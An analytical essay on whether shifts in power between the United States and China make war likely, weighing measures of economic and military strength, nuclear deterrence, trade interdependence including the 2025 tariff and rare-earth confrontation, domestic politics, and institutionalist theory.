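China lost this ground while its economy was growing faster than America's. Market-rate GDP is measured in current prices and converted into dollars, so it also moves with inflation and the exchange rate. In 2025, prices did not rise in China but rose by 2.7 per cent in America, which offset much of the difference in growth. The IMF expects China to grow by 4.5 per cent in 2026 and 4 per cent in 2027, against 2.3 per cent in both years for the United States, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026).

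Purchasing-power parity values both countries' goods and services at the same prices, so a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as one in Chicago. By this measure, China's GDP in 2025 was $41.2 trillion and that of the United States was $30.8 trillion, according to World Bank figures in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. Purchasing-power parity is a better guide than market exchange rates to what a government can get at home, such as soldiers' labour or ships from its own yards, but market rates are better for what it has to buy abroad.

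Scholars of war have often used the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military personnel and military spending. China passed the United States on this index in the 1990s. In version 6 of the data, which runs to 2016, China has about 23 per cent of the world total and the United States has about 13. The index gives high scores to countries with large populations and heavy industry, so it reflects how countries fought in 1914 more than how they would fight now.

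In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by its net resources rather than total GDP. Net resources are what a country has left to use against a rival after feeding, policing and protecting its own people. As a rough substitute, he multiplied GDP by GDP per head. In the 1840s China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the First Opium War, which fits his measure but not total GDP. But the multiplication is crude, because it assumes that the burden of a large population grows in one particular way. A state with a modest income per head can also be a strong military power if it concentrates on weapons, as the Soviet Union did.

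| Measure | China as a share of the US level | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 66% | Below its 2020 level |
| GDP at purchasing power, 2025 | 134% | Rising |
| Composite Index, 2016 | about 170% | Rising when the data end |
| GDP × GDP per head at market rates, 2026 | about 11% | Flat since 2020 |
| GDP × GDP per head at purchasing power, 2025 | about 44% | Rising |

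The last two rows apply Beckley's formula to the GDP figures above, with populations of about 343 million and 1.4 billion. China is far behind on this measure at market exchange rates, and the measure is often cited as proof of that. The same formula puts China at about 4 per cent of the US level in 2010, so its relative standing nearly tripled in a decade before it stalled.

Forecasts are no more reliable than the measures. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, expects China's economy to overtake that of the United States at market exchange rates between 2040 and 2045, according to UNIAN's *Росія вилетить з десятки*. Its previous forecast was 2057. If both countries kept growing at the IMF's rates for 2027, with prices and the exchange rate fixed, China would catch up in about 25 years.

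The bargaining theory is about the odds in a particular war, which none of these figures measures. A war over Taiwan would take place next to China and thousands of miles from most American bases. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report found that new satellites had greatly improved China's ability to track and target American and allied forces. China could keep gaining in the western Pacific even if its share of the world economy never recovered.

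### Is a peaking China more dangerous?

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Beckley argued that China's slowdown makes it more dangerous. In their view, a state is most dangerous when it has risen quickly, developed large ambitions, and begun to fear that its best years are over, because it then has both the means to act and a reason to hurry. They cited Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as examples, and expected the risk of war with China to be greatest during the 2020s. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley studied great powers since the late nineteenth century whose fast growth had given way to a long slowdown, and found that they tended to become more repressive at home and more expansionist abroad.

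This argument applies Copeland's logic to China as the declining state. The logic is sound within limits, but the historical cases fit it less well. Germany's economy was still growing strongly in 1914, and its generals feared Russia's army. Japan's opportunity to act was shrinking in 1941 because the American government had decided to embargo its oil. Expansion abroad also includes much besides war, such as tariffs and the pursuit of foreign markets.

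Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Graceful Decline?* (2011). They studied 18 cases of great powers losing rank since 1870 and found that between 11 and 15 of them responded by cutting back their commitments. Both findings could be right, because MacDonald and Parent studied states that had been overtaken, while Brands and Beckley studied states that had stalled. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, raised a different objection in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024). He argued that Chinese leaders do not believe China has peaked, and that a government won't rush to act if it doesn't think it is running out of time.

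Medeiros's point is hard to check from outside, but it matters because in the bargaining model a state fights because of what it expects, and the rival measures can support different expectations. If Americans go by purchasing power and the Chinese by market exchange rates, each government could conclude that its own country is in decline, and both would have a reason to act early. Both would have a reason to wait if each used the measure that makes its own position look stronger.

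### Do nuclear weapons make the shift irrelevant?

The United States and China can each do so much damage to the other within an hour that, in the bargaining model, no shift in power would make fighting worthwhile. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this kind of destructive power had changed world politics, because having more warheads brings little advantage once each side can strike back after being attacked. A country that expected to lose 20 cities would still have strong reason to avoid war, even if its enemy would lose 100.

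The argument depends on how likely a war is to turn nuclear. Suppose each side's losses in a nuclear war would be a hundred times the value of what is in dispute. A 1 per cent chance of escalation then adds an expected loss equal to the whole prize, which is enough to rule out war in the last section's worked example. If leaders put the chance at 0.1 per cent, it adds only a tenth of the prize and hardly changes the result. The risk of nuclear war therefore restrains leaders much less if they believe they can keep a war over Taiwan limited.

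Glenn Snyder described a related difficulty in 1965, now called the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using force at lower levels. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the 2025 clash a rare instance of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. All these clashes stayed limited, so they can be read as evidence either that nuclear weapons make limited fighting more likely or that they keep it from escalating.

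Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons make war less likely between states that both have them. Earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, but the estimate was that extreme because there were almost no wars or near-wars between nuclear states to count. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the data with more suitable methods in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found no statistically significant difference between nuclear pairs and others. However, there are so few nuclear pairs that even a large effect could go undetected.

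### China's arsenal

China's nuclear force is growing but remains much smaller than America's. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They think China keeps nearly all of them in storage, with at most 34 deployed. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700, and its last official count was 3,748 in September 2023, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). But China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

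The Pentagon's latest report put China's nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s" of warheads through 2024, up from the low 200s in 2020. It said production had slowed but still projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, questions how slower production could yield a massive expansion and suspects that the official figures are too low. By contrast, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, can account for more than 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 of them to new silos that China is still filling.

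On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, Trump said that China would "catch us within 10 years", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. To reach 3,700 warheads by 2036, China would have to add about 300 a year, roughly 15 times the number SIPRI estimates it added in 2025. Reaching even 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take about 75 a year. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, and say China would need to produce new fissile material to go far beyond 1,000. American forecasts have been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 for 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon reported that year.

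If the argument about the nuclear revolution is correct, the test is how many Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike, not whether China reaches parity. A country with a small force kept mostly in storage has reason to worry that too few would survive. Kristensen and Korda think the recent deployments are meant to strengthen China's ability to strike back. In its 2024 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024), the Pentagon attributed the build-up to China's perception of growing competition with the United States. A more survivable force should make a crisis safer, but it could also make China bolder over Taiwan, because American nuclear threats would deter it less there. The stability-instability paradox predicts both effects, and nobody can say in advance which would be larger.

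### Is the long peace just luck?

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, or since 1953 if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this reflects a real decline in war. The statistician Aaron Clauset tested that claim in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Because wars vary greatly in size and the largest are rare, long quiet stretches can occur even if the risk of war stays constant. He calculated that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen and colleagues modelled the whole range of battle deaths rather than concentrating on the largest wars, and found signs of a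 shift toward less deadly wars around 1950.

Whether luck could explain the absence of war between great powers depends partly on which wars one counts. Between 1815 and 1945 there were two world wars, or one every 65 years. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a third is about 29 per cent, so luck could explain its absence. Adding the smaller wars that great powers fought against each other (the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War and the three wars that unified Italy and Germany) makes seven in the same 130 years. At that rate, the chance of none since 1953 is only about 2 per cent.

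The second figure makes pure luck look unlikely, but it exaggerates the case because the earlier wars came in clusters separated by peaceful gaps of more than 30 years. It also doesn't identify the cause. Nuclear weapons, a world with two dominant powers, permanent American alliances and a more open world economy all arrived within a few years of one another. Because the record contains only one such peace, it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them.

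### What the cases support

Power shifts seem to make war more likely between rivals that already have a serious dispute and can reach each other's vital interests. On balance, the tests support this, and so does the contrast between Germany and the United States. But most shifts in the nuclear age have passed without a great-power war, and the evidence is too thin to estimate how likely the next shift is to lead to one, or to say whether the rising or the declining state would start it.

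China's rise is evidence against the stronger versions of the theory that power shifts lead to war. Between 2010 and 2020 its economy grew from 41 to 71 per cent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, about three points a year, and the two countries did not fight. Since then the ratio has moved more slowly and in both directions. Changes in economic output are shifting the balance of power too gradually to cause the sudden loss that can lead to war in the bargaining model. However, none of these measures would capture a gain from AI until it affected production or weapons.

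## Do trade and domestic politics restrain Washington and Beijing?

The institutional explanation holds that trade and domestic politics should make war less likely, whichever country is gaining on the other. Immanuel Kant gave an early version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that republics that traded with one another and joined a common federation would stop fighting. The United States and China don't fit Kant's plan well because China is not a democracy. But they trade a great deal, and both have farmers, exporters and officials who would lose from a war.

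### How trade could prevent a war

The simplest economic argument is that war interrupts trade, so countries that trade have more to lose by fighting. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, objected that a rival can exploit this. Suppose states A and B dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost A $20. A does not know B's costs, which could be anywhere from $0 to $40. A offers B $30, and B fights if its costs are below the $20 average. Now suppose each side also earns $10 from trade, which a war would end. B has more to lose, but A knows this and cuts its offer to $20, so B still fights if its costs are below $20.

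The example comes out differently if A picks the offer that gives it the best result on average, which is $40 with or without trade. B rejects that offer a quarter of the time without trade but always accepts it with trade. A could demand more once there is trade, but it would also lose that trade if B refused. Solomon Polachek and Jun Xiang reached a similar result in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game* (2010). The cost of lost trade can therefore help keep the peace when governments are unsure of each other's resolve. It does less to solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's model of a declining state, doubling the cost of war barely raised the size of the power shift needed to cause a war.

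Gartzke and colleagues thought economic ties mostly keep the peace by letting governments prove their resolve without force. A government that damages a profitable relationship shows that it cares about the dispute more convincingly than one that only makes threats, and the two sides can then settle on terms that reflect its resolve. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany demanded compensation after France sent troops into Morocco. French and British withdrawals from German banks set off a financial crisis, and Germany gave way in November. In 1956 the United States began selling pounds on 5 November to make Britain halt its attack on Egypt, and Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Both are also examples of plain coercion, because the target gave way under financial pressure and didn't just learn about its opponent's resolve.

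Trade also makes conquest less valuable. A country that can buy oil, food and machines has less need to seize the places that produce them, and much of the value of a modern economy lies in skills, suppliers and customers that an army can't capture. Chinese troops could take Taiwan's chip factories, for example, but could not make Dutch, Japanese and American firms keep supplying them. But Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted large revenues from the industrial countries it occupied. And Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty, which it can't buy through trade.

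### What the data show

John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the best-known statistical work on Kant's idea. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they found that democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations all made military disputes less likely between 1885 and 1992. In *Causes of Peace* (2001), they estimated the effects again using nearly 10,000 pairs of states. They counted a dispute whenever one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other, and called it fatal if at least one soldier died. They measured economic ties by the trade between the two states as a share of GDP, using the figure for the less dependent country because that country is freer to fight.

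Their baseline was a pair of neighbouring minor powers with no alliance, little trade, few shared organisations and at least one autocratic government. They then raised each factor from the 10th percentile among neighbouring states to the 90th.

| Change from the baseline | Chance of a new fatal dispute each year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | – |
| More trade | 0.58% | 32% |
| More shared organisations | 0.49% | 43% |
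| A more democratic government in the less democratic state | 0.12% | 86% |
| All three together | 0.04% | 95% |
| A much larger gap in power | 0.25% | 71% |

The last row is less useful to a government than it looks, because it means raising the stronger state's advantage from 1.3:1 to more than 50:1.

The United States and China are still closely tied by this measure. Trade at the 90th percentile was worth 1.25 per cent of the less dependent country's GDP. US Census Bureau figures put goods trade between the two countries at about 2.7 per cent of American GDP in 2022 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. But the 32 per cent reduction may not apply to a war over Taiwan, because it comes mostly from small disputes. A border clash that killed one soldier counts as much in the data as the start of a world war. Missing trade figures also excluded most of the pairs of countries that fought each other in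 Korea and Vietnam. Oneal and Russett argued that excluding them weakened their result, since most of those pairs were a democracy and an autocracy that did not trade with each other.

Peace may cause trade as well as the reverse, because merchants avoid countries that might soon be at war. Oneal and Russett found that a pair's trade over the previous seven years helped to predict a fatal dispute, even after allowing for disputes in the same years. Fatal disputes also cut trade by about a third in the following year, so the effect ran both ways. The method cannot fully separate the two effects, because traders who see trouble coming may leave before any dispute is recorded. Katherine Barbieri, using a different measure of trade, had found that trade increased conflict. Oneal and Russett replied that her result came from pairs of states with little ability to fight each other.

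In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and similar interests in foreign policy explained the peace that others had credited to democracy. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* later tested whether his variables were strong enough to explain it. In one set of results, only financial openness in the 1980s met the necessary condition. Democracy probably matters, but Gartzke's point about finance is still relevant here. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so any protection from open capital markets is weaker for the United States and China than their trade would suggest.

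The usual counterexample to the claim that trade helps prevent war is 1914, when Britain and Germany fought although each was among the other's largest trading partners. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu answered in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the war began among Austria, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties, and that the closely linked powers of western Europe had settled several earlier crises. This supports the claim, but trade did not keep Britain, France and Germany out of the war.

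### When trade becomes a reason to fight

Liberals say economic dependence promotes peace by giving states more to lose from war. Realists say it makes states vulnerable, and that a state may try to escape this vulnerability by seizing what it needs. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, finds considerable evidence for both views. Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), arguing that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about their current trade.

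A country that imports most of its oil has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying. But if it expects its supplier to cut it off, it will lose the trade whether or not it fights, and its dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still has fuel. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941. It attacked Pearl Harbor that December and took the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within months. A supplier in this position may have a commitment problem, because it cannot prove that it will keep selling once the buyer is weaker.

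Hu (2021), reviewing Copeland's book in a Peking University journal, highlights what Copeland calls the trade–security dilemma. A state that depends on trade builds up forces to protect its supplies, its partners become alarmed and restrict trade, and the restrictions confirm its fears. An export ban can therefore weaken a rival while making it more willing to fight. American controls on advanced AI chips carry some of this risk, although an army can operate much longer without new chips than without oil.

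Oneal and Russett tested an earlier version of the theory. They compared a pair of states whose trade had stayed at 1.25 per cent of GDP for seven years with a pair whose trade had fallen to that level from 2.5 per cent, which is close to the fall in US–China trade between 2022 and 2025. The yearly chance of a fatal dispute was 0.58 per cent for the steady pair and 0.55 per cent for the pair with falling trade, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one Copeland's theory predicts. But the test inferred leaders' expectations from past trends, and an embargo usually comes as a sudden break. Monteiro and Debs (2018) raised a more basic objection in *An Economic Theory of War*, that studies like Copeland's do not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Leaders may expect a cut-off in trade because the balance of power is shifting, in which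 case their expectations may not be a separate cause of war.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some governments can threaten a cut-off effectively. The networks that carry the world's payments, data and components tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they called the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, European sanctions and American pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send payment messages, to disconnect Iranian banks. The total value of trade is a poor guide to this power, since rare-earth magnets are a tiny part of American imports but a car factory can't finish a car without them.

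### The confrontation of 2025

The United States and China spent much of 2025 testing how much economic harm each could do to the other. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods soon after returning to office, accusing China of helping the flow of fentanyl, and China replied with tariffs and then with limits on rare-earth exports, as Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* recounts. By mid-April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and its April rules required licences to export seven of these elements and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers soon had to pause production. In May each government cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points.

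The calm lasted until autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered goods made abroad that contained small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year. The United States also cut its existing tariffs by 10 percentage points, and China promised to buy soybeans.

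The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension and said that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* puts the shortfall at $17 billion and reports that Beijing had wanted a longer extension than Washington did. China extended its pause on the rare-earth curbs on 9 November, one day before the old deadline (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

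Mutual dependence may have restrained both governments. Tariffs of 145 per cent threatened American shops with shortages and Chinese factories with closure, and the two sides retreated within five weeks. They have since looked for more trade. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) describes plans for a working group on agriculture and for talks on cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, equal to about a tenth of what the United States imported from China in 2025.

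The other reading is that each side held back because the other could hurt it, and that this restrained Washington more than Beijing. The United States had long refused to discuss one of its export restrictions in trade talks, and suspended it only after China threatened factories across the world. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said China could accept a short extension because the Americans could not end their dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would be back to ask for more.

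The second reading explains the truce better. If the general benefits of trade sustained the truce, it should have weakened as trade shrank. American goods trade with China fell by more than a quarter in 2025, yet the truce came at the end of that year and has held since. The first reading could still hold if the surviving trade was the most valuable part, but much of that trade's value to each side would then lie in goods it can't replace. The confrontation also had some of the effects that Gartzke and colleagues expected of economic signals, since each government accepted real losses and learned how much the other would bear.

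This kind of truce lasts only as long as each country can withhold goods the other needs. Bessent said in November that the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). De-risking means keeping most of the trade while finding other sources for the goods that China could withhold. If it works, China loses its leverage over Washington. China is trying to replace American technology for the same reason. Neither government came close to using force in 2025, so the episode is good evidence about what stops a trade war but only indirect evidence about what prevents armed conflict.

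### Why the democratic peace leaves this pair out

Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought a full-scale war against each other. Scholars have suggested that voters resent paying for wars, that democratic leaders are used to compromise, and that open debate makes it harder to bluff. The effect requires two democracies; as Gartzke and colleagues noted, democracies get into about as many disputes overall as other states do. Oneal and Russett therefore rated each pair by its less democratic member, on a scale from −10 to +10 on which China has long scored −7. The 86 per cent reduction in conflict they found for democratic pairs therefore doesn't apply to the United States and China.

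American institutions can still restrain the president, but they have restrained tariffs more than wars. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not allow a president to impose them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without congressional approval, and Trump did not ask for it before starting the 2026 war with Iran. In a sudden crisis over Taiwan, a president would probably commit American forces before Congress could vote.

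### Who can punish Xi?

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home. Fearon called this an audience cost in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), and argued that it makes threats more believable, because a leader who was bluffing would avoid the risk. He expected democracies to make more believable threats, since voters can remove a leader. Later critics, including Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them to act.

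Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that some dictators also answer to an audience, the officials and generals who could replace them. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) she found that autocracies were about as cautious as democracies when civilian elites could hold the leader to account. Leaders without such control over them started more conflicts and tended to lose more of their wars.

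China used to be a fairly good example of the cautious type. After Mao Zedong's death, senior party figures shared power and came to replace the leader about once a decade. Xi ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. In January 2026 the government announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the most senior general in uniform. China has moved towards the type that Weeks found more dangerous, but outsiders can't tell how far, because a leader who removes his top generals may be either safe from them or seriously threatened by them.

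Nationalist protest is the closest thing China has to an angry electorate. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argued that Beijing uses it as a signal. Allowing protests shows resolve, because they are dangerous to an authoritarian government and hard to stop once they grow, and preventing them shows a wish to calm things down. In 1999, the government let crowds attack American diplomatic buildings after NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the government kept protesters off the streets and settled the dispute in 11 days.

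Audience costs can prevent a war that would start because one side wrongly thought the other was bluffing, but they also make it harder for either leader to back down once both have made public threats. A Chinese leader who had promised to stop a Taiwanese declaration of independence and then backed down would have to worry about both protesters and the party elite.

### Two leaders and an election

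Trump attributes the thaw to the two leaders themselves. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi had met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

Individual leaders can change what a country does. *Hit or Miss?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2009) compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that narrowly failed, since the difference is often luck. The deaths of autocrats changed their countries' political systems, and assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. But friendship between leaders is a weak guarantee of peace. The German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar, who were cousins, exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" in the last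 days before their countries went to war in 1914.

Trump and Xi's relationship cannot by itself explain why tensions eased, because both men were also in charge in April 2025, when their tariffs passed 100 per cent. By that October, each had seen the damage the other could do to his country's economy, and Trump had to consider farmers before the midterm elections. The thaw probably came faster because the two men could make decisions without persuading a sceptical legislature, but a reversal would be just as fast for the same reason.

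Democrats won control of Congress in those elections, and the new Congress is due to meet on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires. The president will still run tariff policy and diplomacy, but Congress can hold hearings and write restrictions on China into bills that are politically hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Both parties have supported such restrictions. Republican losses may also make Trump keener on a deal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm sales could help him politically, particularly in agricultural states. So domestic politics could support the thaw this winter, but mainly because it suits the immediate needs of one president, who must leave office in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit.

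### What would survive a change in the balance?

If China pulled well ahead of the United States or fell well behind, and nothing else changed, a war would still interrupt trade and ruin exporters in both countries. Oneal and Russett found that trade reduced disputes even after they accounted for the gap in power between each pair of states, so the balance of power does not fully explain trade's effect. American courts and elections would work as before, and so would whatever control the Chinese party elite still has over its leader. These restraints do not depend on the balance of power, but they are modest for the United States and China, and most of them have moderated economic policy better than they have prevented the use of force.

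Chokepoints are different because they are part of the balance of power. China's hold on rare earths and America's hold on chip technology would each weaken as soon as the other side found a substitute. Because these holds restrain them, both countries have a reason to look for one.

Even ordinary trade depends indirectly on the balance of power. Much of the American effort to reduce dependence on China came after China's rise began to alarm Washington. A shift in power can therefore reduce the trade that was supposed to keep the shift peaceful.

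## Do international institutions restrain great powers or only reflect their interests?

Oneal and Russett found that countries that belong to many of the same international organisations fight each other less. The organisations may restrain their members, but countries that already get on may also join more of the same ones. The same doubt applies to hotlines and trade boards. If two governments talk only while relations are good, the talks do little to keep the peace.

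### Keohane's argument

The best-known defence of institutions is Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). America's economic lead over Europe and Japan had shrunk by then, and many scholars expected the trade and monetary rules built under that lead to decay with it. Keohane accepted the realist premises that states pursue their own interests and that nobody can enforce their agreements. He argued that states would still want institutions, because deals that would benefit everyone often fail when nobody can tell who is cheating or when each takes too much effort to negotiate.

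Institutions help by supplying information. Inspections and regular reports raise the chance of catching a cheater and warn the other side before it suffers much harm. Institutions also give states a reason to comply now, because a state caught cheating may lose the benefits of later cooperation.

A simple example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement, and 1 a year after it collapses. A state that cheats gains 5 a year until the other side finds out and ends the agreement for good. If discovery takes one year, keeping the agreement is the better choice for any government that values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. That threshold rises to 71 per cent if discovery takes two years, and to 79 per cent if it takes three. Better information that speeds up discovery can therefore give even a fairly impatient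 government a reason to keep the agreement.

Institutions also make bargaining easier. Officials who meet under standing procedures don't have to settle each time who attends and what counts as evidence. They can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. Keohane thought institutions were easier to keep than to create, so they could outlast the balance of power that produced them.

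### Can a strong state tie its own hands?

In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed great wars in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and asked what a state should do when it suddenly has far more power than any other. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or practise strategic restraint, which means accepting rules that limit its own use of power so that weaker states will accept its lead. Ikenberry argues that a state that chooses restraint gives up some freedom while it is strong, but gets an order that is easier to maintain and may still favour it after its lead has shrunk.

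Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. American officials tied themselves to their allies through NATO's joint command and through economic bodies in which the allies had a say. Ruggie (1995) writes that these officials had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed these aims. One objection is that a state strong enough to lead can also ignore its own rules, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council.

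Strategic restraint would address Fearon's commitment problem if a rising state could use it. If China could bind its future leaders, a declining United States would have less reason to act early. But Ikenberry thought a promise of restraint was most believable from a democracy, because other governments can watch it make decisions and lobby its officials. He was also describing a bargain between one leader and its followers, and neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the other's lead.

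### Mearsheimer's attack and the reply

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. In his view, the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power, and obey them while that remains useful. He agreed that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he considered it an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credited the balance of power behind it.

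Keohane and Martin (1995) answered in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that nobody had claimed institutions could prevent war regardless of the balance of power. They argued that, for a given set of powers and interests, having an institution makes a difference. They also noted that NATO was preparing to expand five years after Mearsheimer predicted, in 1990, that it might fall apart without a Soviet threat.

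They then asked why governments spend so much money and effort on institutions that supposedly do nothing. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and find institutions more congenial, but it is hard to believe that this explains what so many governments have done over so many years. Still, the spending shows only that governments expect some benefit from institutions. That benefit may be influence over their allies rather than restraint on anyone.

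Mearsheimer also thought that Keohane's logic was weakest in military matters, because the victim of cheating on a trade deal can retaliate next year, while the victim of cheating on an arms deal might lose a war first. Keohane and Martin replied that information is especially valuable when the stakes are high, since a government that knows little about its rival has to plan for the worst. Both points are sound. In the example above, cooperation depends on the victim surviving to end the agreement, so it depends on how much damage the cheater can do before the victim finds out.

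Mearsheimer's other main objection was that states care about relative gains. Suppose an agreement would make the United States richer by $3 billion and China richer by $5 billion. If the United States cares only about its own gain, it should sign. If it fears China, it may refuse, because China would gain $2 billion more and wealth can pay for weapons. Mearsheimer took this point from Joseph Grieco and cited studies in which states worried much more about who gained most than about cheating. One covered American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. But Japan was an ally that the United States had no reason to fear, so security can't explain much of that concern.

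Keohane and Martin accepted that relative gains sometimes matter and asked when. They cited Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains should matter less if the common gains are large or if more than two states are involved. With many states, a country that gains less than one partner may still gain more than all the others. They added that an institution can show each side what the other is getting and help to even out the gains, for instance by turning a split of 3 and 5 into 4 and 4. Mearsheimer replied that Snidal had conceded that relative gains have important consequences when there are only two players. The United States and China are closer to that two-player case than most pairs of countries have been, so the objection is stronger for them than it was for the Western economies that Keohane studied.

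They also disagreed about the evidence. Mearsheimer argued that a case of cooperation shows that an institution matters only if fear of cheating would have prevented the cooperation without it. He thought Keohane's case, the International Energy Agency, failed that test, because it was set up to help Western countries cope with oil shortages and did badly in the crisis of 1979. Martin had studied the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain persuaded its European partners to keep their sanctions on Argentina by making concessions on the European Community's budget. Mearsheimer replied that Britain could have struck that bargain without the Community. Martin and Keohane answered that countries outside the Community, apart from the United States and some members of the Commonwealth, gave Britain little support.

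Their best example is Ronald Mitchell's study of the treaties against dumping oil at sea. Early rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but inspectors could rarely check this in mid-ocean. Later rules required particular kinds of tanks, which anyone could see in port, and these rules had a large effect. Power and interests had changed little in between, so the rules themselves probably made the difference. But few governments consider tanker design a matter of national survival, so the result may not apply to security agreements.

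### Obeying rules that cost nothing

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this record doesn't show that treaties work, because states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A country that plans to build 90 warships and signs a treaty allowing 100 will comply perfectly, but the treaty will have changed nothing. The paper calls a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from what a state would otherwise do. Deep treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger penalties, and a good record with shallow treaties is little evidence that states would keep deep ones.

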